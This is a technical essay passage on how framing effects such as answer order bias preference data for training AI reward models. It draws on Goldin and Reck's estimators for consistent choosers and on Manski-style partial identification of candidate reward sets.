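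Filtering out comparisons that disagree across frames makes the ranking of a disputed pair depend on how the model generalizes from other pairs, rather than on the mix of frames in the data. The last stage of training can then magnify an accidental difference.

One could defend this generalization. If people consistently prefer accurate answers in other comparisons, a reward model might rank the more accurate answer higher in a disputed pair, and that may be a better guide than a verdict that depends on the order of the answers. But this has to be tested, and models often generalize less well than their developers hope. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges on problems with known answers. All of the judges lost some accuracy on questions not in their training data, and judges trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse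 on answers from newer, stronger ones.

Singh and colleagues could measure these losses because they knew the correct answers, but there is no answer key for disputed preferences. If the developer filters the test data the same way as the training data, the test contains no disputed pairs either, so a high score is no evidence of how the model ranks them.

Any single reward has this problem, however good the data are. The rewards that describe frame 1 and frame 2 both satisfy the agreed comparison of M′ with M, but they rank K and M in opposite orders. To leave K and M unranked, the developer has to keep more than one reward.

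## What consistent choosers reveal about everyone else

In most preference data each person judges a pair only once, so an agreement filter can't identify the people who would have changed their choice if the answers had swapped places. Goldin and Reck developed a method that uses such data to estimate how many people choose consistently and what those people prefer, without identifying any of them. It also puts bounds on what everyone else prefers.

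### Counting consistent people without identifying them

In Goldin and Reck's example, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data. Suppose 40% agree when they have to opt in, and 65% agree when they have to opt out to refuse. The order of two answers can have the same effect. Suppose each annotator in a large group compares answers A and B once, and 65% choose A when it comes first but only 40% when it comes second.

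An annotator who chose A when it came first may prefer A or may pick whatever comes first. The label is the same in both cases, so no filter can identify which individual annotators prefer A. Showing everyone both orders would help, although Goldin and Reck caution that which frame people see first can affect their choices.

It is possible to say more about the group as a whole, given frame separability (order does not affect which answer a person prefers) and three further assumptions:

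1. Random assignment: chance decides who sees which order, so differences between the two sets of choices come from the order and not from the people.
2. The consistency principle: anyone who would choose the same answer in both orders prefers that answer.
3. Frame monotonicity: the order never pushes anyone the other way. Nobody who would choose A in second place would reject it in first place.

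Monotonicity makes choices against the frame informative. The 40% who chose A in second place would also have chosen it in first place, so they are consistent and prefer A. The 35% who chose B when A came first would also have chosen B when B came first, so they are consistent and prefer B. Random assignment means that both percentages apply to the whole group. If a₁ is the share choosing A when it comes first and a₂ the share choosing A when it comes second, then

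$$\text{consistent} = a_2 + (1 - a_1) = 75\%, \qquad \text{share of them preferring } A = \frac{a_2}{a_2 + (1 - a_1)} = \frac{0.40}{0.75} = 53\%$$

The other 25% choose whichever answer comes first.

Shuffling the order and pooling the labels would give A 52.5%, which is close to 53% only because the consistent annotators are almost evenly split. Pooling counts each person who follows the order as half a vote for each answer, which pulls the result towards 50%. If 80% of people were consistent and 90% of those preferred A, pooling would give A 82% instead of 90%. Goldin and Reck conclude in *The analysis of survey data with framing effects* (2018) that randomizing and pooling "generally does not identify a useful parameter".

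### Limits on what everyone prefers

The 25% who follow the order may have preferences too, but their choices do not reveal them. If a share s of this group prefers A, the share of all annotators who prefer A is 0.40 + 0.25s, which ranges from 40% if none of the group do to 65% if all of them do. A has a majority only if s is above 40%, and the data do not show whether it is.

These limits depend heavily on monotonicity. Goldin and Reck call people who always go against the frame "frame-defiers", which here means people who always pick the second answer. The table shows two groups that would produce identical data.

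| Choice when A is first | Choice when A is second | Share with no defiers | Share with as many defiers as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40% | 5% |
| B | B | 35% | 0% |
| A | B | 25% | 60% |
| B | A | 0% | 35% |

In the last column only 5% of annotators are consistent, and all of them prefer A. The other 95% could prefer either answer, so the share of all annotators who prefer A could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. The estimate for consistent annotators weakens less. Defiers add equally to the apparent supporters of each answer, which pulls the estimate towards 50%, so at least 53% of consistent annotators still prefer A. *Framing Effects in Survey Research* (Goldin and Reck, 2016) reports that its estimator remains less biased than pooling when frames push people in different directions.

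Defiers can also cause errors in an agreement filter that uses majority votes. Suppose 70% of annotators choose A when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The filter keeps the pair because A wins in both orders. If monotonicity holds, between 60% and 70% of people prefer A, so the filter's result is correct. If it doesn't hold, as few as 30% could prefer A, and a large majority could prefer B.

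Monotonicity is doubtful for AI judges. *EigenBench* (2025), which has language models judge one another's answers, found that Claude 3 Haiku significantly favored the last answer and GPT-4.1 Nano the first. A panel that includes both models contains defiers. Noise has a similar effect, since a judge who tosses a coin each time will pick the answer shown second in both orders a quarter of the time.

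Single choices can refute monotonicity but can't confirm it. If any subgroup of annotators chooses A less often when it comes first, by more than sampling error would explain, some of them must be defiers. Finding no such subgroup is weaker evidence, because a larger number of people who favor the first answer can mask a few defiers.

### When consistent people represent the rest

To get from the consistent annotators to everyone, let Y* be 1 for a person who prefers A and 0 for one who prefers B, and let C be 1 for a consistent person and 0 otherwise. The covariance of Y* and C is E[Y*C] − E[Y*]E[C], and E[Y*C] equals E[C] times the share of consistent people who prefer A. Dividing by E[C] and rearranging gives

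$$E[Y^*] = E[Y^* \mid C = 1] - \frac{\mathrm{cov}(Y^*, C)}{E[C]}$$

Consistent people's preferences are representative of everyone's if and only if preference and consistency are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that only 20% of the inconsistent annotators prefer A. The covariance is then 0.0625, and by the formula the share of all annotators who prefer A is 0.533 − 0.0625/0.75 = 45%. Most annotators therefore prefer B, even though most of the consistent ones prefer A.

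Dropping disputed comparisons therefore creates selection bias, the error of generalizing from a group that differs from the rest. More data would only give a more precise estimate of the consistent choosers' preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, which is one reason not to assume that the covariance between consistency and preferences is zero.

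The formula works only if every annotator has a Y*, including those whose choices never reveal it. On a view that Goldin and Reck associate with the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people whose choices follow the frame may have no preference that deserves weight, in which case the 53% needs no correction. Bernheim, who calls true preferences a fiction, would also object to estimating them.

Which group's preferences matter also depends on the decision. Goldin (2016), in *Which Way to Nudge*, considers a sandwich shop that gives customers a free apple or orange and has to decide which basket to put closer to the till. Consistent customers get their favorite either way, so if reaching for the farther basket takes no extra effort, the shop should consider only the inconsistent ones. A chatbot normally gives users one answer rather than a choice, so both groups' preferences matter.

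### Traits and stakes

Whether the correlation between consistency and preferences is likely to be zero depends on why people are inconsistent. In one of two models that Goldin and Reck compare, consistency depends on a person's traits, education or experience, regardless of the decision. Consistent people are then representative of everyone else unless the same factors also affect preferences. Experienced annotators, for instance, might be both harder to sway and fonder of technical answers.

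In the other model, comparing the options properly takes effort, and people make the effort only if enough is at stake:

$$C = 1 \iff |\Delta u| > \gamma$$

Here Δu is how much better A is than B for that person, and γ is the effort of comparing them. Suppose A contains a safety warning and B does not. Of every 100 annotators, 45 prefer A, and 40 of these care enough to compare the answers. The other 55 prefer B, but many only mildly, so just 35 compare. The remaining 25 take whichever answer comes first. Again, 65% choose A when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, and a developer who relied on the consistent annotators would wrongly conclude that most people want the warning.

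If stakes explain inconsistency, the people the filter ignores have the least to lose, since each loses at most γ from a wrong answer. That would partly reassure a developer who cares about total benefit rather than how many people benefit. But γ and Δu describe the annotator, who will never use the answer, and a user with the same mild preference might have much more at stake.

There is evidence for both models. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) had GPT-4 score pairs of answers from 1 to 10 in both orders. Order affected its verdicts significantly when the scores were within a point of each other, and much less when they were at least three points apart. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, also describes position bias as strongest when the answers are close in quality. This pattern resembles the stakes model, although the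 results compare how one judge handles different pairs, not how different people judge the same pair.

*Different defaults affect different groups differently* reports a randomized survey experiment on Dutch pensions in which a default's effect depended on people's traits. Making either a three-year suspension or a doubling of contributions the default raised the share of people choosing it by 22 percentage points. The suspension default had the strongest effect on people with low incomes and high pension entitlements. The doubling default mainly affected people who were patient and did not procrastinate, and especially those who were impulsive. Because the two defaults swayed different people, a correction for one frame may not suit another.

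### Adjusting for traits and varying the effort

If a developer has data on the traits that link consistency to preference, they can apply the method within each group of similar people, assume that the inconsistent members want what the consistent ones want, and weight the groups by size. If half the annotators in the example are experienced and half are new, the developer would estimate each group's preferences from its consistent members and give the two groups equal weight.

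| Annotators | Choose A when first | Choose A when second | Consistent | Consistent annotators who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 75% | 70% | 95% | 74% |
| New | 55% | 10% | 55% | 18% |
| Everyone | 65% | 40% | 75% | 53% |

Experienced annotators make up half the group but 63% of its consistent members. Most consistent members prefer A, but weighting experienced and other annotators equally gives an estimate of 46% for the whole group.

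The adjustment works only if preference and consistency are uncorrelated among people with the same recorded traits, which is unlikely if inconsistent people are the ones with less at stake. The traits that Ghafouri and colleagues examined explained little of the variation in consistency, so adjusting for them would probably achieve little.

Another approach is to change how easily the frame sways people. Goldin and Reck define a decision quality instrument as something that affects whether people choose consistently but not what they prefer. Candidates include time pressure and having people memorize a ten-digit number before they choose.

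In their numerical illustration, recast here, a second group of annotators gets more time. They choose A 50% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, so 95% of them are consistent, up from 75%. The share who are consistent and prefer A rises from 40% to 45%. Among the annotators whom the extra time made consistent, the share who prefer A is therefore

$$\frac{0.45 - 0.40}{0.95 - 0.75} = 25\%$$

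Among people whose choices depend on the order when they are under time pressure, most prefer B. The new figures also narrow A's overall share to between 45% and 50%, so A can no longer have a majority, whatever the last 5% prefer.

To use an instrument, a developer must assume that it makes nobody less consistent and doesn't change anyone's preferences. Extra time might fail more subtly if hurried annotators skip the end of both answers. Some of them will then make the same mistake in both orders, and will change their minds when they have time to read. The calculation would attribute that change to the people whom the extra time made consistent. Goldin and Reck suggest testing an instrument on choices that show no framing effect, where it should make no difference.

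Instruments also need a lot of data. Even with 1,000 annotators in each of the four combinations of order and time, the 25% figure would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way, according to the error formula in the *Online Appendix* to Goldin and Reck (2018).

### Results from a pension plan

Goldin and Reck applied their method to 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance company. In April 1998, the company switched from asking new employees to opt in to its pension plan to enrolling them unless they opted out. Participation was 49.1% among people hired before the change and 85.9% among those hired after it. The assignment was not random, but the two cohorts were broadly similar in pay, age, sex and race.

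If monotonicity holds, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enroll. Pooling the two regimes equally would have given 67.5%. The share of all employees who prefer to enroll depends on further assumptions.

| Assumptions beyond random assignment and the consistency principle | Share of all employees who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% to 100% |
| Monotonicity | 49.1% to 85.9% |
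| Monotonicity, and consistent employees are at least as keen to enroll as the rest | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Monotonicity, and employees with the same pay, age, sex and race have similar preferences whether or not they are consistent | 75.0% |
| Monotonicity, and only the stakes determine consistency within such groups | 69.2% |

Participation rose in every demographic group after the change, as monotonicity requires. Groups with more consistent employees were also more likely to prefer enrolling. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and among consistent employees, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolling. The 77.7% of consistent employees who prefer enrolling is therefore probably higher than the share among all employees. Among inconsistent employees, the estimated share is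 70.9% if traits explain the difference and 56.1% if stakes do.

No one observed what these employees really preferred, so the study can't show which row is correct. Goldin and Reck offer one outside check. The employer's contributions vested after two years, which made the plan less attractive to people who expected to leave sooner. In the groups where fewer people appeared to want the plan, fewer were still at the company two years later, and the estimated preferences accounted for over 90% of the variation in retention between groups. This suggests that consistent refusals often had a sensible reason, though youth and low pay could make people quicker to leave and more tempted by cash now.

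### Mistakes that no observed frame reveals

That second possibility is a problem for the consistency principle. Present bias is a pull towards immediate rewards that people would resist if they chose in advance. Goldin and Reck imagine a choice between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, in which only the default varies. An impatient person who pays attention takes the smaller payment under both defaults. The method classifies this person as consistent and records a preference for the smaller payment, even if the larger one would better serve their long-term interests.

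The same thing happens with preference data if only the order of the answers varies and annotators choose the longer one without checking whether the extra text is useful. Suppose A is longer and 40 of every 100 annotators choose it in both orders, but 10 of those 40 would prefer B if they read both answers properly. Then only 30 of the 75 consistent annotators prefer A, which is 40% rather than 53%. The limits on the share of all annotators who prefer A fall from 40–65% to 30–55%, so the true share may lie outside the interval the method gives.

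Length predicts some verdicts even when the order of answers is random. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked the answers of five models, and the longer answer won 53.7% of the 149,290 pairwise comparisons implied by the rankings. This slight preference need not be a mistake, because a longer answer may be more useful. Swapping the order can't show whether the judges are biased toward length or the longer answers are more useful.

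*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) shows a clearer failure. It tested AI judges on 4,200 pairs of answers, in both orders. Several criteria favored different answers, and the study treated picking the answer that won on more criteria as against the rules. The judges chose the same answer in both orders 577 times, and every time it was the one that won on more criteria. The same conflicts recurred across models, so the 577 choices are not independent evidence, but they clearly show that judges can choose the same answer in both orders without following the rules.

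Judges' favoritism towards their own model family also persists when the order of the two texts is swapped. Awuni and colleagues suggest that judges may prefer familiar text, and a text's familiarity doesn't depend on its position. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, by roughly a factor of two per token (a word or part of a word). Accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

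Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method recovers preferences only when an observed frame causes all the mistakes. Otherwise it estimates what people would choose without that frame's influence but with any other biases. An analyst would also have to offer the choice well in advance to detect present bias in the payment example. A developer could detect careless choices of long answers by padding one answer and seeing whether annotators who have shown that they read both still choose it.

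When several frames vary, Goldin and Reck compare only the two extreme combinations. Suppose annotators also see an arbitrary earlier score. The developer would compare choices made when A comes first and has the higher score with choices made when B has both advantages. Each frame must push everyone's choices in the same direction, regardless of the other frame. If 75% choose A in the first case and 30% in the second, only 55% of annotators are consistent, and the share of all annotators who prefer A lies between 30% and 75%. Checking for more biases makes the consistency principle more believable but widens that range.

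### What a preference dataset would have to record

The usual training record omits the order in which the annotator saw the answers. All of these corrections require that information, and the developer must also know that the order was random. Wording and any earlier scores shown on the screen must likewise be recorded and randomized. Adjusting for traits also requires information about each annotator, and using an instrument requires deliberately varying something like the time allowed.

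The number of labels needed per pair is a bigger obstacle. With 100 annotators in each order, the 53% in the example has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Showing that more than half of the consistent annotators prefer A would take about 720 annotators in each order for a single pair. A developer could instead combine many pairs with the same contrast, such as answers with and without a warning, but the assumptions would have to hold across all the pairs.

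With repeated judgments, the developer would rely less on assumptions. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of people and AI systems evaluating answers in several languages, duplicated a random 10% of its comparisons with the options flipped. On average, over 90% of verdicts stayed the same for both people and the AI evaluator. If the same person judges both versions, the developer can see who picks the answer shown second both times, and can estimate the number of defiers instead of assuming there are none.

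Some repeats should keep the options in the same order, so the developer can tell order effects from noise. For two of the three closed models tested in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), repeating a multiple-choice question in the same order changed the answer about as often as reordering the options did.

Annotators also need a way to report a tie. Goldin and Reck assume that everyone strictly prefers one option, so their method treats an indifferent person who picks the first answer as having a hidden preference. *BayesJudge* proves that forced choices can't reveal how common indifference is. A 60–40 split could come from a group with no indifferent members, or from one where 90% are indifferent and both they and the rest split 60–40 when forced to choose.

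Even a dataset with all of this may give the developer only a range for the share of people who prefer A. If that range is 40% to 65% and the reward gap has to reproduce the share, the gap could be anywhere from −0.41 to 0.62, so the developer can't tell which answer should score higher.

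## Describing the reward as a set of candidates

If the reward gap between two answers could be anywhere from −0.41 to 0.62, fitting a single reward requires an assumption that decides which answer is better. A developer can instead keep the whole set of candidate rewards and rank two answers only if every reward in the set orders them the same way.

### Starting from weak assumptions

The idea comes from the study of partial identification, the situation in which even unlimited data narrow an unknown quantity only to a set of values. The economist Charles Manski has worked on it since the 1980s. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, summarizes the logic of empirical research as

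$$\text{assumptions} + \text{data} \rightarrow \text{conclusions}$$

Manski starts with assumptions that are easy to defend and reports the whole set of values they allow, rather than following the usual practice of adding assumptions until only one value remains. He then shows how much each stronger assumption would narrow the set. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) defines this set as all the values that could have generated the observed distribution of data under the stated assumptions. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces sampling error but does not narrow the set.

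Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions get stronger. He contrasts his approach with the economist Milton Friedman's advice that scientists pick one of the hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Friedman suggested simplicity and fruitfulness as criteria but admitted that the choice would be partly arbitrary. Manski knows of no good reason to think simpler hypotheses are more often true. Reward learning mostly works the way Friedman advised. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most methods return an arbitrary member of the candidate set, treat it as the true reward, and give no estimate of the loss if it isn't.

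A common objection is that the sets are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of surveys with missing answers in 1954, but later dismissed the results for this reason. Manski replies that a wide set correctly reflects how little the data and the credible assumptions establish. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025), he also criticizes researchers who switch to a question they can answer exactly, such as a treatment's effect on one part of a population, when the decision concerns the whole population. The same criticism applies to an exact figure for consistent annotators if the chatbot will also serve the inconsistent ones.

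### From comparisons to inequalities

An agreed comparison of x over y becomes an inequality, and the candidate reward set contains every reward that satisfies all of them:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : r(x) > r(y) \text{ for every agreed comparison of } x \text{ over } y \,\}$$

A disputed comparison adds no inequality, because the choice, and therefore the direction of the inequality, changes with the frame. Each new inequality either shrinks the set of candidate rewards or leaves it unchanged.

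Inequalities about particular answers reveal little about other answers unless the developer assumes something about what makes an answer good. Suppose every answer has scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy and warmth, and that the reward is

$$r = w \times \text{accuracy} + (1 - w) \times \text{warmth}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

The pair (5,1) denotes an answer with an accuracy of 5 and a warmth of 1. Annotators choose (5,1) over (2,3) in every frame, so 5w + (1 − w) > 2w + 3(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 0.4. They also choose (2,4) over (4,1) in every frame, which gives w < 0.6. The candidate set therefore contains the rewards with w between 0.4 and 0.6.

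This set also ranks pairs that nobody asked about. The answer (3,3) has a reward of 3 whatever w is, while (4,1) has a reward of 1 + 3w, which is below 2.8 throughout the set, so (3,3) dominates (4,1). The set can't rank (3,3) against (4,2), because the reward of (4,2) is 2 + 2w, which is below 3 if w is less than 0.5 and above 3 if w is more. The developer could ask annotators about this pair. If they chose (3,3) in every frame, the upper limit on w would fall to 0.5, but if their choice depended on the frame, the set would stay the same.

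The formula and the choices both narrow the set of candidate rewards. The table shows which answer ranks higher as the assumptions get stronger, using the same two agreed comparisons throughout.

| Assumption about the reward | (2,5) or (4,1) | (3,3) or (4,1) | (3,3) or (4,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| More accuracy or warmth is better, other things being equal | (2,5) | Unranked | Unranked |
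| The weighted sum above | (2,5) | (3,3) | Unranked |
| The weighted sum, with accuracy counting for more than warmth | (2,5) | (3,3) | (4,2) |

Few people would dispute the second row. The last row ranks all three pairs, but someone who values warmth more would reject its ranking of (4,2) over (3,3). Rejecting it is consistent with every agreed comparison.

Economists face the same limit when they infer preferences from behavior. In *Identification of Preferences and Evaluation of Income Tax Policy*, Manski (2012) asked what people's working hours under one tax reveal about their preferences between income and leisure. Those hours may rule out some predictions about how much the same people would work under a different tax, or none, so it may be impossible to say which tax is better.

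### Rewards that fit the agreement and rewards that describe the frames

"Set of rewards" can mean two things. The compatible set, such as the range from 0.4 to 0.6, contains every reward that satisfies the agreed comparisons. The frame set contains one reward for each frame, which describes the choices people make in that frame, and all mixtures of those rewards.

Suppose people choose as if w were 0.55 in frame 1 and 0.45 in frame 2. The frame set then runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and lies inside the compatible set. The frame set always lies inside the compatible set if each frame's choices follow a reward. When the frames agree on a comparison, each frame's reward scores the winner above the loser. Any weighted average of these rewards does too, because an average of positive gaps is positive.

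Dominance over the compatible set is therefore more demanding. For example, (1,5) has reward 5 − 4w and (4,1) has reward 1 + 3w, so (1,5) is better whenever w is below 4/7, or about 0.57. Both frames favor (1,5), but the compatible set leaves the pair unranked because it also contains weights above 4/7, such as 0.59. If the developer asked about this pair, the answers would lower the upper limit on w from 0.60 to 0.57.

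The frame set ranks more pairs than the compatible set, and dominance over it is the same as P* when each frame has its own reward. But the developer has to estimate a separate reward for every frame, from the disputed comparisons as well as the agreed ones. The disputed comparisons help with this. If people choose (4,2) over (3,3) in frame 1 and the reverse in frame 2, then w is above 0.5 in frame 1 and below 0.5 in frame 2. The compatible set needs only the agreed comparisons, and because it is wider, it gives some protection against untested frames. It allows for a frame in which w is 0.58, but not one in which w is 0.70.

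### Why comparing lotteries closes the gap

Asking about more pairs shrinks the compatible set towards the frame set, but ordinary answers may not be enough to make the two sets equal. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the narrowest range that agreed comparisons can establish is from 3/7 to 4/7. Without the weighted-sum formula, the gap between the two sets can be much larger.

Suppose both frames rank three answers in the same order, so they agree on every comparison. We set the reward of the best answer to 1 and that of the worst to 0. The middle answer has a reward of 0.6 in frame 1 and 0.4 in frame 2. From the agreed comparisons alone, we can tell only that its reward is between 0 and 1.

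A lottery that gives the best answer with probability 70% and the worst otherwise has an expected reward of 0.7, so people prefer it to the middle answer in both frames. The compatible set doesn't determine this ranking, because it includes rewards that assign the middle answer a value of 0.9. If the developer asks about lotteries with different odds, people in both frames prefer the lottery when the chance of the best answer is above 60%, and the middle answer when it is below 40%. These comparisons limit the middle answer's value to between 0.4 and 0.6, exactly the range that mixtures of the two frames' rewards cover. Lotteries matter for chatbots because a chatbot's policy is a lottery over answers.

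Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved a general theorem about such rankings. Standard expected utility theory assumes that a person can rank every pair of lotteries, and derives a single utility function. Dubra and colleagues drop that assumption and keep the others, including independence, which requires that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion does not change their order. They also require a form of continuity, so that the ranking survives when lotteries change gradually towards a limit. A ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

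$$p \succsim q \iff \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) \ge \sum_x q(x)\,u(x) \text{ for every } u \in U$$

The symbol ≿ means "at least as good as", and p(x) is the probability that lottery p gives answer x. By the same theorem, two sets give the same ranking if they become identical once we expand each to include everything we can get by mixing its members, multiplying them by positive numbers and adding constants, along with the limits of the results.

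Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, work out what this implies for a society that respects its members' unanimous preferences. Their mathematics also applies to frames in place of individuals. Suppose there are finitely many frames, each with its own reward u_d, and that the frames agree on at least one strict comparison. A reward then respects every agreed comparison of lotteries only if it has the form

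$$r = \sum_d \theta_d\, u_d + \gamma, \qquad \theta_d \ge 0$$

where γ is a constant and at least one weight is positive. With all those comparisons in hand, the compatible set contains only rescaled mixtures of the frames' rewards, so the two sets give the same ranking. Danan and colleagues extend the result to individuals whose own preferences are incomplete. For frames, this covers the realistic case in which the data leave a set of rewards within each frame. Under a technical condition, the compatible rewards are then mixtures that take one reward from each frame's set.

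Developers normally ask annotators to compare single answers, and annotators would find questions such as "this answer for certain, or a 70% chance of that one?" awkward. The compatible set therefore usually stays wider than the frame set, so some options that are worse in every frame will look undominated.

### Ambiguity that remains without framing

Even with every framing effect removed, the set would contain more than one reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, follow Manski in describing this ambiguity rather than adding assumptions to remove it. They ask which changes to a reward would leave even unlimited data exactly the same, and call these changes invariances. The table covers tasks with several steps and a reward at each step. It omits rewards for steps that can never occur, which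 cannot be learned from any data.

| What the system learns from | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behavior of any length | None |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Moving reward between steps, or adding the same total to every run |
| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | The changes above, multiplying by a positive number, and possibly others |
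| Comparisons of lotteries over complete runs | Moving reward between steps, adding the same total to every run, or multiplying by a positive number |

Reward can be moved between steps without changing the total. For example, if an assistant asks a clarifying question and then answers, rewards of 0 and 10 for the two steps give the same total as rewards of 4 and 6, so we can't distinguish them by comparing complete conversations.

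Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than error-free ones. Skalse and colleagues assume Bradley-Terry noise, in which people make more mistakes when the options are close, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. Turning an agreed comparison into an inequality discards this information, since an option that wins 95% of the labels gives the same inequality as one that wins 60%. A developer could keep the win rates and get a much smaller set of candidate rewards. But Skalse and colleagues warn that the extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and framing effects don't have that form.

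Knowing the order of outcomes is not enough to choose between risky actions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. People rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is worth 11 or 9. But the risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the best action differs even though the rankings are the same.

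Comparing only stretches of equal length can also leave the best behavior undetermined. Knox and colleagues describe a task in which an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points to every step changes none of these comparisons, but the agent then gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

Some ambiguity is harmless to a developer who only wants the best policy, because moving reward between steps does not change which policy is best. But ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can become harmful when the environment changes. A system that infers rewards from behavior may learn only the average reward of each action. If an action has two equally likely outcomes and an average reward of 5, the outcomes could be worth 10 and 0, or 5 each. Once the first outcome becomes 90% likely, the average is 9 in the first case and still 5 in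 the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that data of this kind can leave the rewards almost unconstrained wherever the outcome probabilities have changed.

### When the conflict is over time

Inferring rewards becomes harder when people's plans are inconsistent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents who discount later rewards hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). This pattern fits human choices better than a constant discount rate does.

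In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the benefits have a reward of 30. Before buying, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. If both moments are admissible frames, the comparison between exercising and going home is disputed, even though the rewards are the same in both.

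A resolute agent handles the conflict by sticking to its first plan and exercising. A naive agent doesn't foresee its change of mind, so it joins and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and never joins. Skalse and Abate prove that a system usually can't recover enough of the reward to find the best policy for someone who discounts consistently, even given the agent's type and exactly how it discounts. For any reward, there is another that produces the same behavior but makes a different policy best for the consistent discounter. This holds in nearly every task of limited length, unless the consistent discounter gives the next step the same weight as the agent does.

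### Wrong assumptions and empty sets

A candidate set can exclude the true reward if the assumptions used to build it are wrong. Suppose annotators chose (5,1) over (2,3) partly because it was shorter. The weighted sum has no term for length, so the inequality w > 0.4 doesn't follow, and the true weight could be 0.3. More comparisons might then shrink the set around the wrong values without revealing the error.

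The same thing can happen when a system makes a wrong assumption about what people are judging. Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a wall, which ends before the car hits it, with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. They expect most people to prefer the second because the driving is better. A system that assumes people add up the rewards within each clip would infer that scraping a wall earns more than not touching one. In their data, a model based on the quality of decisions predicted people's preferences better than one based on the sum of rewards.

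Temptation can similarly mislead a system that infers preferences from choices. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), someone eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A model without inconsistent discounting infers that the person prefers donuts. A model that includes it, and so allows for temptation, gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe.

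Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human choice is free of such errors. They cite experiments in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them. Learning the model of behavior from the same data as the reward does not fully solve the problem. They cite a proof that a learner that prefers simplicity will always have degenerate solutions available.

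Sometimes the assumptions and the data contradict each other, and no reward satisfies all the inequalities. A cycle of agreed comparisons always causes this, but it can also happen without a cycle. Suppose annotators also choose (4,2) over (2,5) in every frame. This requires w > 0.6, but their choice of (2,4) over (4,1) requires w < 0.6. The two choices form no cycle and may both be sensible, since extra warmth could matter less once an answer is already fairly warm. In that case the weighted sum is the wrong formula, and a reward that rises more slowly at high levels of warmth would fit both choices.

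The other common cause is noise. If each agreed comparison has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 500 of them contain no error is below 1%. An empty set at least shows that something is wrong, but a mistaken inequality can also exclude the true reward while leaving others in the set, which then looks more precise than it should.

A developer can respond to an empty set by allowing small violations. If the chosen answer's reward may be up to 0.25 lower than the other's, the two conflicting comparisons allow any w from 0.55 to 0.65. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) takes a similar approach to estimating causal effects. When the data contradict an assumption of statistical independence, it gradually relaxes the assumption, which enlarges the set of possible effects. A developer who allows violations has to defend their permitted size as an assumption.

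### The arbitrary scale of each frame's reward

Multiplying a frame's reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes none of the choices it predicts, even between lotteries. If x has a higher reward than y in every frame, it still does after any such rescaling, so dominance is unaffected. But averages and worst cases compare numbers from different frames, so they depend on how each frame's reward is scaled.

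The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 illustrate this with ordinary rescalings. We can make the weights add up to 1, as before, divide every reward by w to measure it in points of accuracy, or divide it by 1 − w to measure it in points of warmth.

| Units | (4,2) in frames 1 and 2 | (3,3) in frames 1 and 2 | Higher average | Higher worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 3.10 and 2.90 | 3.00 and 3.00 | Tie | (3,3) |
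| Points of accuracy | 5.64 and 6.44 | 5.45 and 6.67 | (3,3) | (4,2) |
| Points of warmth | 6.89 and 5.27 | 6.67 and 5.45 | (4,2) | (3,3) |

In every row, frame 1 ranks (4,2) higher and frame 2 ranks (3,3) higher. But changing the units changes which answer has the better average and which has the better worst case, and in the last two rows these are different answers.

One natural fix is to rescale the scores in each frame so that the best available answer gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The comparison between two answers then depends on which others are available. If the third answer is (3,1), then (4,2) has the higher average, but if the third answer is (1,3), then (3,3) does. The third answer determines which of the other two ranks higher, even though it scores no better than (3,3) in either frame.

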